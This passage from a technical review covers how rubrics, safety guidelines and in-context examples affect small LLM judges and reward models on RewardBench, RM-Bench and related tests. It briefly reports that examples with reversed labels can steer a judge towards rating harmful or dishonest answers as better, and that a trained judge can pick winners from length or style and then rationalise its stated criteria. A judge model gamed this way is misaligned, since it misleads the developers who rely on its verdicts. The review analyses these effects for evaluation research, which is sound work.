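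Each figure in the last column measures a guideline's effect on top of those already in the prompt, so it depends on the order in which the guidelines were added. The refusal guideline, for example, might have added more if it had come first. Removing the guidelines one at a time from the finished prompt would show what each contributes to it.

Accuracy fell when the prompt also included the guideline on asking for clarification. Xu and colleagues suggest that too many rules overload the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model may well have trouble applying five rules at once, but this rule could also have lowered accuracy by itself. It covers "possibly problematic" questions and recommends inviting the user to explain further. In RewardBench's Safety pairs, the better answer either refuses or helps, so a rule that makes non-committal replies more probable could favour the wrong answer. The ablation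 did not swap the clarification rule for a harmless one of the same length, which would have separated the two explanations, so the drop is weak evidence for a general limit on the number of rules.

Xu and colleagues chose the four-guideline prompt after seeing its scores on RewardBench, then reported their method's performance on the same benchmark. Picking the best of several prompts on the test itself tends to inflate the result, because the top score is partly due to chance. The inflation is probably small here, since the four guidelines raised accuracy by 9.2 points over using no prompt, and the standard error is only about 1.1 points with 740 pairs and accuracy around 90%. Guidelines that an automated search had tuned on a different safety dataset also reached 87.6%.

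The evidence for choosing between similar prompts is much weaker. The guideline on sensitive topics added 1.4 points, or about 10 pairs, and lowered accuracy on Reasoning. Xu and colleagues note that two or three guidelines did about as well on safety as four.

### The same rubrics on three sizes of Qwen3

The Qwen3 study gave its rubrics to three models, which generated verdicts without reasoning first. Each pair came with the rubric for its own subset, so the results measure how well the rubrics work on their own subsets, not how well they transfer to others.

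| Category | 0.6B, no rubric | 0.6B, rubric | 1.7B, no rubric | 1.7B, rubric | 4B, no rubric | 4B, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% | 71.0% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% | 44.7% | 46.6% | 49.7% | 60.1% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 47.8% | 44.0% | 71.6% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% | 51.7% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

The two larger models improved most on Safety, by 12.9 and 11.2 points. The 4-billion-parameter model also gained 8.8 points on Chat Hard, where the rubrics include a warning about polished answers to the wrong question. Reasoning scores hardly changed. The largest model was already right 95% of the time on Chat, so a rubric could do little to help and could lower its score. The model lost about two points there, or seven pairs, which could be chance.

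The Safety gains are real, but the rubrics make the task easier than it might be in deployment. Each safety rubric specifies whether the right response is to refuse or to answer. For the 490 pairs that set a refusal against harmful compliance, the judge only has to identify the refusal. Someone has already decided that the request is dangerous, which is often harder. Xu and colleagues used one prompt for the whole Safety category, so their 91.6% and the Qwen3 model's 95.3% measure different things. A developer who wants to use the Qwen3 rubrics on unsorted requests must first separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and every sorting mistake would give the judge the wrong rule.

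### Why a written policy helps more than advice to be correct

The Qwen3 study attributes the Safety gains to the task being "policy-driven". A safety policy supplies decisions that the judge cannot work out from the two answers, such as whether a refusal may offer alternatives. A mathematics rubric is mostly an instruction to prefer correct work, which doesn't help the judge find a mistake.

The same models' results with reasoning support this explanation. Reasoning before the verdict, without a rubric, raised Qwen3-4B's Reasoning score from 77.1% to 96.1%, compared with 78.5% for the rubric alone. On Safety, the rubric did better, scoring 95.3% against 87.7% for reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning left the Safety score almost unchanged at 71.7%, while the rubric raised it to 84.5%. Working through a solution reveals mistakes in mathematics, but it does not give a model a policy it lacks.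 The rubric also added less computation on Safety, about a quarter, while reasoning added about a third for Qwen3-1.7B and half for Qwen3-4B.

Safety criteria may also be easier to apply because many concern features that are plain in the text, such as whether an answer refuses. Qualities like clarity and completeness are matters of degree, and people disagree about them too. When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's judgements on single criteria by hand, most of the disagreements concerned completeness, specificity and clarity, and few concerned facts or explicit constraints.

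*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that ranks answers first by hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, and breaks ties using scores on qualitative principles. About 41% of pairs tied on the hard rules, and in those the principles favoured the better answer only 58% to 59% of the time. Pairs that tie on the rules are probably closer in quality and so harder to judge, which would explain part of the low accuracy. Still, a criterion such as "contains no step-by-step instructions for causing harm" is likely to help a small judge more than "is responsible".

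When Xie and colleagues asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model whether an answer met a single criterion, its verdict was usually wrong or unreadable. A safety rubric requires several such checks on two answers, and then an overall choice. The longer prompt also disrupted the model's output format, and unreadable verdicts rose from 2.8% to 5.8% on Safety and from 7.5% to 16.4% on Reasoning. This increase would explain at most 3.0 of the 3.8 points the model lost on Safety, even if every unreadable verdict counted as an error. The model gained seven points on Chat, where the worse answer is often plainly worse, so it did respond to instructions to some extent.

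### Longer prompts and weaker judges

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about detailed prompts. Its judges, which ranged from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, used reference answers to mark models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Two short prompts, of 45 and 58 tokens, only asked for the evaluation. A 245-token prompt added guidelines, and a 301-token prompt added both guidelines and examples. The researchers measured agreement with humans using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement.

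Only GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models seemed to benefit from more detailed instructions, and only slightly. The other judges agreed less with humans as the instructions grew. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges cannot follow many instructions at once. Their strongest judges already agreed well with humans without any guidelines, presumably because "correct" needs little explanation in a trivia quiz. The experiment therefore tested instructions on a task where judges had little need for them. It also increased length and detail together, so it can't show which one lowered agreement.

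Qwen3-1.7B is smaller than most of the judges that did worse with detailed instructions in 2024, yet a rubric raised its Safety score by 12.9 points. Model size alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a judge can use instructions. Newer training probably helps, and so does an instruction that gives the judge information it lacks.

Detailed criteria can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), researchers gave judges, including the much larger GPT-4o, fuller definitions of qualities such as naturalness in conversation. Ratings then varied far less when the prompt changed, but a measure of how reliably they separated better texts from worse ones improved only slightly. Developers whose judge becomes more consistent with a longer rubric should still check its verdicts against labelled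 pairs.

Judges also have trouble assessing several criteria in one reply. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of answers about images, once with a separate prompt for each criterion and once with all the criteria together. Although the combined prompt told the judges to treat every criterion independently, it made them more likely to pick the same winner on all of them. The researchers' explanation is that a language model predicts each verdict from text that includes its earlier verdicts. Separate prompts reduce the problem, but a rubric with five criteria then requires running the judge five times per pair.

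Usually, no single wording suits every criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared three prompts on five criteria. For 36 of 84 combinations of judge and language, each of the three prompts was the best on at least one criterion. The strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, varied by less than one point on average across the prompts, so the choice of wording matters more for weaker judges.

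### Models trained to follow written principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to judge answers by whatever criteria appear in its prompt. They wrote 200 principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. The model reads a principle, a request and several answers, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded rankings close to those on which several large language models agreed, and penalized confusing a very good answer with a bad one more heavily than swapping two similar ones.

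They used 150 principles for training and kept the other 50 for a new test, RABench. Its answer key also came from agreement among four large models. Two people then checked each ranking and discarded any that either thought invalid. These are the shares of pairs each version ranked correctly.

| Judge | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
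| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

Training improved accuracy by 10.6 points on principles the model had not seen. The version without principles still ranked about two thirds of pairs correctly, presumably because some answers are better by almost any standard. The full model scored 14.5 points higher than that version, which is a better estimate of how much the principles contribute. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model could not reason before scoring, so a developer has to pay for longer outputs as well as training.

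The comparison with GPT-4.1 makes both models look somewhat better than they are, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models used to produce the answer key, and Yu and colleagues used a similar method to produce the training labels. The two human checkers reduce the risk that a high score reflects only imitation of large models, but they only accepted or rejected rankings and did not write their own.

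A principle can also correct a known bias. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which a concise, correct answer is paired with a detailed, well-formatted but wrong one. Yu and colleagues instructed the judges to put factual accuracy ahead of style and length. RewardAnything scored 84.4% on the hard pairs, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B before training and 52.6% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model given the same instruction. When Yu and colleagues varied the principle, versions that clearly ranked goals and set them out as structured rules generally worked better.

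It is harder to tell whether such training makes a judge follow instructions more closely or just improves its judgement. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter judge trained from Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 examples, agreed with medical experts on 74% of judgements, against 64% for the original model, and with finance experts on 71.7%, against 66.4%. Both models received the same prompts, so the gain could come from better judgement under any prompt. A direct test would keep the two answers fixed, reverse the instruction and count how many verdicts reverse. Comparing RewardAnything's results with and without principles comes closer to such a test, and the results suggest that its training did strengthen the effect of instructions.

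Training can also weaken the link between criteria and verdict. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges that write their own rubric, decide which answer wins on each criterion, and then pick an overall winner. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only picking the correct overall winner raised overall accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%. They argue that a judge trained this way can choose a winner from cues such as length or style and then fill in the criteria to match.

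Their remedy is a separate model that evaluates one criterion at a time without access to the overall verdict. During training, the judge also gets a reward whenever its decision on a criterion matches that model's. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.75% and overall accuracy to 76.68%. The judge wrote its own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't directly show how it would treat a developer's criteria. But it does show that a judge's overall score can rise while it gives less attention to the stated criteria.

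Self-written rubrics may also omit the policy on when to refuse, which makes safety instructions useful. Chen and colleagues list scores of 59.3% and 63.8% on RewardBench Safety for two earlier rubric-based judges built on Qwen3-8B, RubricARM and RubricARROW. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge reaches 87.7%, below the 95.3% that the untrained Qwen3-4B achieved with hand-written rubrics that specified when to refuse. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that larger judges wrote for themselves barely improved their accuracy, but principles filtered by whether they led to the known right answer helped noticeably. This filtering requires labelled pairs, but the result suggests that judges can use good principles more easily than they can find them.

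### A procedure for building the prompt

The evidence favours starting small and making each criterion earn its place. The following procedure needs a few hundred labelled pairs from the domain.

1. Divide the pairs into a development set and a test set, and put the test set aside. In a safety domain, both sets should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, with their own accuracy figure, so that a prompt cannot succeed merely by favouring refusals.
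2. Write down the candidate criteria before looking at any scores. The researchers behind *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* fixed theirs before collecting data, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Choose criteria that state a policy or name a visible feature of an answer, and say which takes priority when two conflict.
3. Measure the judge on the development set with no prompt and with the generic prompt. Start from the generic prompt, so that later gains reflect the criteria and not the mere presence of a prompt.
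4. Add one criterion and run the same pairs again. Count the verdicts that changed from wrong to right, the verdicts that changed from right to wrong, and the unreadable ones.
5. Keep the criterion only if accuracy rises by more than chance would explain. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, 30 verdicts improve and 20 get worse. The gain is two points, but if each change were a coin flip, a gain at least that large would occur about one time in ten. That calls for more pairs before accepting the criterion.
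6. When no further criterion helps, try removing the earlier ones one at a time, since a later addition may have made them unnecessary. Then run the final prompt once on the test set and report that score.

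## Choosing in-context examples and counting their cost

An in-context example is a comparison, shown with its answer, that a developer puts in the prompt before the pair to be judged. It shows one case of a preference, from which the model must infer the rest, whereas a rubric describes the preference in general terms.

### What goes into an example

Xu and colleagues gave their density-ratio judge examples with four parts: a request, a good reply, a bad reply, and an explanation of what is wrong with the bad one. The explanation helps because two replies usually differ in several ways. In one of their mathematics examples, the request is to solve 3(x − 2) = 9. The good reply works through the steps to x = 5, and the bad reply gives only the answer. Both are correct, so a model could infer a preference for shown working or just for longer answers. The explanation gives the intended reason,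 which is that a bare answer doesn't help the user understand the method. This standard differs from the one in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the worse solution contains an error.

The format of the examples has to suit the way the judgment is read from the model. For a density ratio, it is enough to mark one reply as good and the other as bad, but if the judge generates verdicts, the examples need to include them. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, each example consists of a question, answer A, answer B and the correct letter, with no explanation. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses much the same layout to show a model a dataset's preferences before the model writes a program to do the judging.

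Developers also have to decide whether to use the same examples every time. Xu and colleagues drew one at random from a pool for the domain each time they labelled a pair. They hypothesized that variety makes a reward harder to exploit. When they compared 17 single examples, the differences were small enough to be noise, so choosing carefully among reasonable examples may not be worth the effort for that method. A fixed set makes two runs of the judge comparable.

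*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites earlier work showing that language models favour the label that appears most often in the examples and the label that appears last. If five of seven examples are labelled "A", a judge may favour "A" whatever the answers contain. Using an even number of examples, with each letter correct in half of them, and shuffling their order reduces the risk.

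### Telling a criterion from a format or a bias

When adding examples to the prompt raises a judge's accuracy, the judge may have learned what to prefer, or only how to write a verdict that the software can read. The letters in the examples may also have offset the judge's existing bias towards one position. A developer can separate these effects by changing the examples' labels and running the same test pairs again.

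| Change to every example | Effect on the example | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange answers A and B, and change the letter to match | The same answer is still marked as better | Changed verdicts point to a bias from the letters |
| Change the letter but leave the answers in place | The worse answer is now marked as better | Reversed verdicts mean the judge takes its criterion from the examples |
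| Assign the letters at random | The examples no longer show a consistent preference | Any gain that remains comes from the format or subject matter |

The second change also turns a majority of A's into a majority of B's, so it works best on a set that already has equal numbers of each.

Examples help the smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, partly by fixing its output format. It gives some unreadable verdicts with a plain prompt, and five examples eliminated them. Its Reasoning score nevertheless fell from 51.5% to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. Its Safety score rose by 9.1 points to 56.9%, but the repaired verdicts can explain at most 2.8 of those points. Qwen3-4B gave almost no unreadable verdicts even without examples, so any gain it gets from them comes from something else.

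Researchers have mostly tested reversed labels on classification, where a model assigns a label to a single text or says how two texts are related. Krishna Kumar tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight such tasks. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with eight correct examples, and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels were all wrong. Most of the gain did not depend on the labels being right. A score below 50% on a yes-or-no task suggests that the model was giving one answer far too often, and examples of any kind may have corrected that.

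The result was different for film reviews, where the same model already classified more than 90% correctly as positive or negative. Eight examples with reversed labels cut its accuracy to about 48%. If it had fully adopted the reversed labels, it would have scored below 10%, so the examples disrupted its old rule without replacing it. A single reversed example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points.

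An earlier study, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), found that reversed labels lowered the accuracy of large models on several tasks but left that of small models roughly unchanged. Newer small models are apparently more responsive to reversed labels, though not enough to learn a rule that contradicts their training. Judging may differ somewhat, because "A" and "B" have no meaning of their own, unlike "positive" and "negative". But training also shapes which answers a judge model rates as good, and reversed examples have to overcome that.

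### Three, five and seven examples on Qwen3

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* is the most direct test of how many examples a small judge needs. It compared giving the model examples with giving it rubrics and with letting it reason in writing before its verdict. The table shows RewardBench scores for Qwen3-4B, with the average computation relative to the plain prompt in the last column.

| Prompt or method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
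|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 | 79.11 | 1.00 |
| 3 examples | 92.04 | 65.46 | 90.61 | 80.70 | 82.20 | 3.74 |
| 5 examples | 93.30 | 68.86 | 91.35 | 79.73 | 83.31 | 5.83 |
| 7 examples | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 | 83.63 | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 | 83.97 | 1.28 |
| Reference answer | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 | 85.28 | 1.42 |
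| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 | 89.66 | 1.82 |

The average gives each category equal weight. For the plain prompt it is (95.11 + 60.09 + 84.19 + 77.06) / 4 = 79.11, and for seven examples it is (94.27 + 69.41 + 91.69 + 79.15) / 4 = 83.63. Seven examples add 4.5 points but use about eight times the computation of the plain prompt. A rubric adds 4.9 points with about 1.3 times the computation, and reasoning adds 10.5 points with about 1.8 times. The averages for seven examples and the rubric are too close to say which is more accurate, but the rubric uses much less computation.

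The first three examples add 3.1 of the 4.5 points. The next four, for a total of seven, add only 1.4 points, slightly lower the Reasoning score, and more than double the computation. Almost all of the benefit is on Chat Hard and Safety.

Safety is again the exception, with both the rubric and the examples beating reasoning. Three examples beat it by 2.9 points, and in the smaller models seven examples beat it by about 8 to 10. Like a rubric, examples can supply a policy that the model lacks. The study leaves combining rubrics with reasoning for future work, although that would be the natural thing to try on Safety.

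In the table, the reference answer, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also gives a good gain for the computation it adds, especially on Reasoning. But that figure excludes the computation Sonnet used to write the answer, and for open-ended requests, one good answer may not help much in judging another. A majority vote over repeated verdicts tripled the computation and gained only 0.9 points.

Smaller models benefit from examples by about the same amount, as the RewardBench averages show.

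| Prompt or method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| 3 examples | 54.3 | 70.4 | 82.2 |
| 5 examples | 55.3 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| 7 examples | 56.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 |
| Rubric | 52.9 | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 62.0 | 77.9 | 89.7 |

Seven examples add between 4.2 and 4.5 points at every model size. The rubric's gain varies more with size and is less than a point for the smallest model. On Safety, Qwen3-0.6B scores 58.0% with seven examples and 44.0% with the rubric, both too low for a usable safety judge. Imitating a solved case may be easier for a very small model than applying a list of rules, although unreadable verdicts account for part of the gap.

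### Where the computation goes

Each example contains a request and two complete answers, so it is about as long as the pair the judge has to assess. A prompt with k examples is therefore about k + 1 times as long as one without, so three, five and seven examples should require four, six and eight times the computation. The measured averages for Qwen3-4B are 3.74, 5.83 and 8.16 times.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* estimates the computation needed to read a prompt of L tokens as

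n[(4 + 2r)Ld² + 2dL²],

where n is the number of layers in the model, d is the width of each layer, and r is how much wider the model's feed-forward blocks are. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the second grows with its square, because every token attends to the others. On Chat pairs, reading the prompt makes up more than 97% of Qwen3-4B's computation when there are seven examples.

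Reasoning adds to the output instead. On Reasoning pairs, it multiplies the computation spent on output by about seven but total computation by only about two and a half, because the judge still reads the same question and answers.

These ratios are a rough guide to what a developer would pay. The estimates give the same input computation for all three model sizes, which cannot be right in absolute terms. They also assume that the model rereads the examples for every pair. If the examples are always the same and come first in the prompt, the developer can store and reuse the model's processing of them, which removes most of the extra cost. Drawing a new mix of examples each time gives up much of that saving. Reasoning can be slower and more expensive than the factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model writes its output one token at a time and commercial services usually charge more for output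 than for input, whereas a rubric adds little computation or expense.

### Examples in the first large study of machine labels

In-context examples were already giving mixed results in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested whether preferences from a language model could replace human labels in training. It prompted the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences, using zero, one or two examples, and measured the model's agreement with human preferences on summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies.

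| Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

Adding examples improved agreement only on harmlessness. On summaries, agreement with a more detailed prompt fell from 77.4% without examples to 69.8% with eight. To check whether they had picked a bad example, the researchers ran the one-example prompt on summaries ten times, each with a different random example. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as that prompt scored without an example. The researchers suggest that the model already understood what makes a good summary and that the examples distracted it.

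The harmlessness result agrees with the Safety gains on Qwen3, although the two studies used very different models. Asking PaLM 2 to reason first usually helped, but by less than 1.5 points. Qwen3-4B gains far more from reasoning, probably because its developers trained it to reason before answering, while PaLM 2 was only prompted to. On summaries, adding two examples to the reasoning prompt lowered agreement from 78.0% to 76.8%.

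The size of the labelling model mattered more than any of these changes to the prompt. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large PaLM 2, 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the large model chose the same position on 18% of pairs. The extra-small model did so on 56%, and in nearly all of those it chose the second summary. The comparison of sizes used a prompt without examples, so it doesn't show whether examples would have helped the smaller versions more.

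The study also estimated that a machine-labeled comparison cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 rates, including a second run with the summaries swapped, and that a human label cost $0.67. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, or roughly 400 tokens. Adding eight examples of that length to the prompt would have raised the cost to about $0.25 per comparison, and using eight examples lowered agreement the most.

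### Training a model to learn from examples

If untrained models make poor use of examples, developers can train a model to use them. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their method, which they call in-context reward modelling, differs from ordinary reward modelling in that the model also reads a set of solved comparisons, and its scores depend on the preference those comparisons share.

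The model produces two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities that depend on the examples. The confidence numbers combine into a single positive quantity τ. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, which is a spread of plausible values for the preference probability. The spread centres on μ and becomes narrower as τ grows.

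For training, Hong and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other comparisons from the same dataset in front of each comparison, and minimised

−E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

Here z is a preference probability drawn from the model's distribution, N is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term pushes the model to favour the answer labelled as better. The second penalises it for moving away from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely. Dividing by N lets the model become more confident as it sees more examples. The loss is lowest when

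μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With the chosen setting, λ = 0.1, this gives 0.92 for one example and 0.99 for 16. The penalty therefore prevents a single example from producing certainty.

One experiment tested the Qwen3-4B version on RM-Bench, with examples drawn at random from the same domain as the test pairs. The examples were also given to two ordinary reward models, one trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and one called GRM.

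| Examples | In-context reward model | Bradley–Terry model | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 70.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 65.7% | 68.0% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 67.8% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 70.8% | 67.8% | 64.9% |

The trained model improves by more than 10 points as the number of examples rises from one to 64, while the ordinary reward models get worse. Their training never included in-context examples, so the extra text probably just interferes with their judgments.

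Despite this rise in accuracy, the in-context model needs 64 examples to roughly match the standard Qwen3-4B, which scores 70.3% when prompted as a judge with no examples. The half-point difference between them is within the variation between runs, so a developer who wants ordinary preferences on RM-Bench gains almost nothing from the method. The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompted judge had been through general instruction training, while the in-context model started from the base version of Qwen3-4B.

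The choice of examples matters a lot when there are few of them. The standard deviation over four runs fell from 12.6 points on chat and 15.4 on safety with one example to 3.0 and 0.5 with 64. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the drop is large enough to suggest that adding examples reduces the effect of a poor selection.

### Following reversed preferences

The advantage of in-context reward modelling is that examples can change the model's preferences, which in an ordinary reward model are fixed after training. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two datasets on safety, helpfulness and honesty, so that the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers. With more examples, the model followed the reversed preference more often, in up to 89% of cases.

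They also tested the model on moral dilemmas while varying the share of reversed labels from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Their ideal was a model that follows the reversed preference on 30% of pairs when 30% of the labels are reversed, and likewise for the other shares. The in-context model missed this target by 0.099 on average with eight examples and by 0.076 with 64. A judge that ignored the examples and always kept the original preference would miss by 0.5. Matching proportions is only one possible aim, since a developer with a few mislabelled examples would prefer a judge that follows the majority.

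The penalty on overconfidence was mostly responsible for this behaviour, and training on examples alone was not enough to produce it. When the researchers kept the examples but used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the average error on a safety dataset with 32 examples was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for their full method.

The untrained Qwen3-4B judge saw the same partly reversed examples on the moral dilemmas, and it was further from the target than the trained model at every number of examples, from 8 to 64. This is the most direct evidence that an untrained small judge responds weakly to the preference in its examples, and Krishna Kumar's film reviews also support this. The 4.5 points that Qwen3-4B gained on RewardBench don't contradict it, because the examples there agreed with preferences the model largely had already. A handful of examples may not make an untrained judge adopt a developer's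 standard if it departs from common opinion, such as a preference for bare refusals without any offer of help. A developer can easily test how much the judge uses the examples by reversing their labels and counting how many verdicts change.

There may also be limits to what any model can learn this way. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer cannot recover some people's preference probabilities from "which is better" labels alone, even with unlimited examples. These labels don't directly record how strongly someone prefers an answer, and the paper proposes adding the time people took to decide. The theorem concerns exact recovery of the probabilities by a very small model, so larger models may still pick the correct answer.

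A judge that follows its examples closely will also follow bad ones. Hong and colleagues mixed examples of requests that deserve an answer with examples of requests that deserve a refusal. As the share of the first kind increased, the model became better at recognising wrongful refusals and worse at recognising harmful compliance. They recommend restricting access to unsafe examples and keeping separate safety filters in place whatever preference the examples express.

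## The labour of designing prompts, and automating it

Adapting a judge by prompting avoids training but still takes human work. Someone has to decide what makes an answer good, put that into instructions, write or find examples, label pairs to test the prompt on, and revise the prompt when the judge's verdicts look wrong. Software can do much of the writing and testing, but people still have to supply the standard for judging answers.

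| Job | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the criteria | Suggest criteria from a task description or labelled pairs | Accept, change or reject them |
| Write the instructions | Draft and test many versions | Check that the text states the policy they want |
| Provide examples | Choose the most useful labelled comparisons | Supply the labels |
| Label test pairs | Pick which pairs to show people | Say which answer is better |
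| Revise the prompt | Detect falling agreement and search for a better prompt | Keep labelling, and decide whether the standard has changed |

Studies tend to measure this work in labels rather than hours. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) built a judge for an AI assistant that helps chemists at AstraZeneca design drugs. Five experts each scored 35 of the assistant's outputs on four qualities, giving 700 judgements, which was as many as the experts' availability allowed.

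The experts disagreed even when they had the written definitions to refer to. One judged that 1 of 30 outputs fell short of the assistant's intended scope, while another judged that 13 did. When the experts scored five outputs a second time, they repeated their original score 82% of the time on average, so a prompt that matched their labels perfectly would also have to match their inconsistencies.

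### Criteria that change as people read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that divides the work between a person and a language model. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and a model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion. Each test is a short program or a judge prompt that passes or fails an output. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests whose results best match these grades.

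Nine practitioners who use language models in their work tried EvalGen. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria. One option in the tool asks users to grade at least five outputs before they choose any criteria, and even people who started this way refined their criteria later. Some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading outputs.

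In the hacking example, a developer might start with the rule "refuse harmful requests politely". They wouldn't notice that the rule doesn't cover offers of cybersecurity resources until they read a refusal that makes one. The pairs they labelled before then may follow a different standard from the pairs they labelled afterwards. A prompt search that treats all the labels as equally correct would then try to satisfy both standards.

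The study involved nine people and one task, so it can't show how far criteria usually drift, but it gives developers a reason to regrade their first labels before using them to tune a prompt. Many tools make this harder, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several that require users to state their criteria at the start.

### A search that writes its own guidelines

Xu and colleagues used a search to automate the writing of guidelines for their density-ratio judge. The search needs a starting prompt and labelled pairs from the domain.

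1. Start with a seed prompt, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant."
2. Ask a language model, in their case Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to propose N new guidelines.
3. Add each guideline separately to the current prompt, and measure how often the judge then picks the better answer in the labelled pairs.
4. If the best of these N prompts beats the current one, adopt it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop. The search also stops after a set number of rounds.

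For safety, the pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that other people had already labelled. The search added two long guidelines to the seed prompt. One is for the assistant to avoid information that could spread hate, incite violence or promote stereotypes, and to steer the conversation towards education and empathy. The other calls for respectful, evidence-based dialogue and recommends rephrasing divisive or misinformed questions. Neither mentions jokes or fiction, although the handwritten guideline on those had brought the largest gain.

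| Prompt | RewardBench Safety | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| Automatic guidelines | 87.6 | 78.3 |
| Handwritten guidelines | 91.6 | 79.9 |
| Automatic guidelines and examples | 89.8 | 81.8 |
| Handwritten guidelines and examples | 91.0 | 82.5 |

The automatic prompt scored 4.1 points higher on Safety than the seed prompt and 4.0 points lower than the handwritten one, the latter a difference of about 30 pairs. The comparison favours the handwritten prompt because Xu and colleagues had selected it by its RewardBench scores. With examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 1.2 points, or about nine pairs, which could be chance. But the examples came from the researchers' own pool, so this result doesn't show what automation can do alone.

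The automatic guidelines also lowered the average over all four categories, because Reasoning fell from 87.8 to 80.0 and Chat Hard from 60.8 to 53.7. The search scored its candidates only on safety pairs, so it did not penalise guidelines that lowered scores in other categories.

The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time and never goes back. So it can't remove a guideline that a later one has made unnecessary, and it will miss two guidelines that help only when used together. It also replaces human effort with computation. Each candidate requires four log-probability scores per pair, so testing 10 candidates on 500 pairs takes 20,000 scores per round.

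### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will partly select for luck. Suppose K prompts all have the same true accuracy p, and the developer tests them on n labelled pairs. If their errors are independent, the winner's expected score is roughly

p + z_K · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z_K is the average highest value in K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 prompts, z_K is about 1.63. With a true accuracy of 80% and 100 pairs, the square root is 4 percentage points, so the winner should score about 86.5% even though it is no better than the others. With 1,000 pairs it should score about 82.1%.

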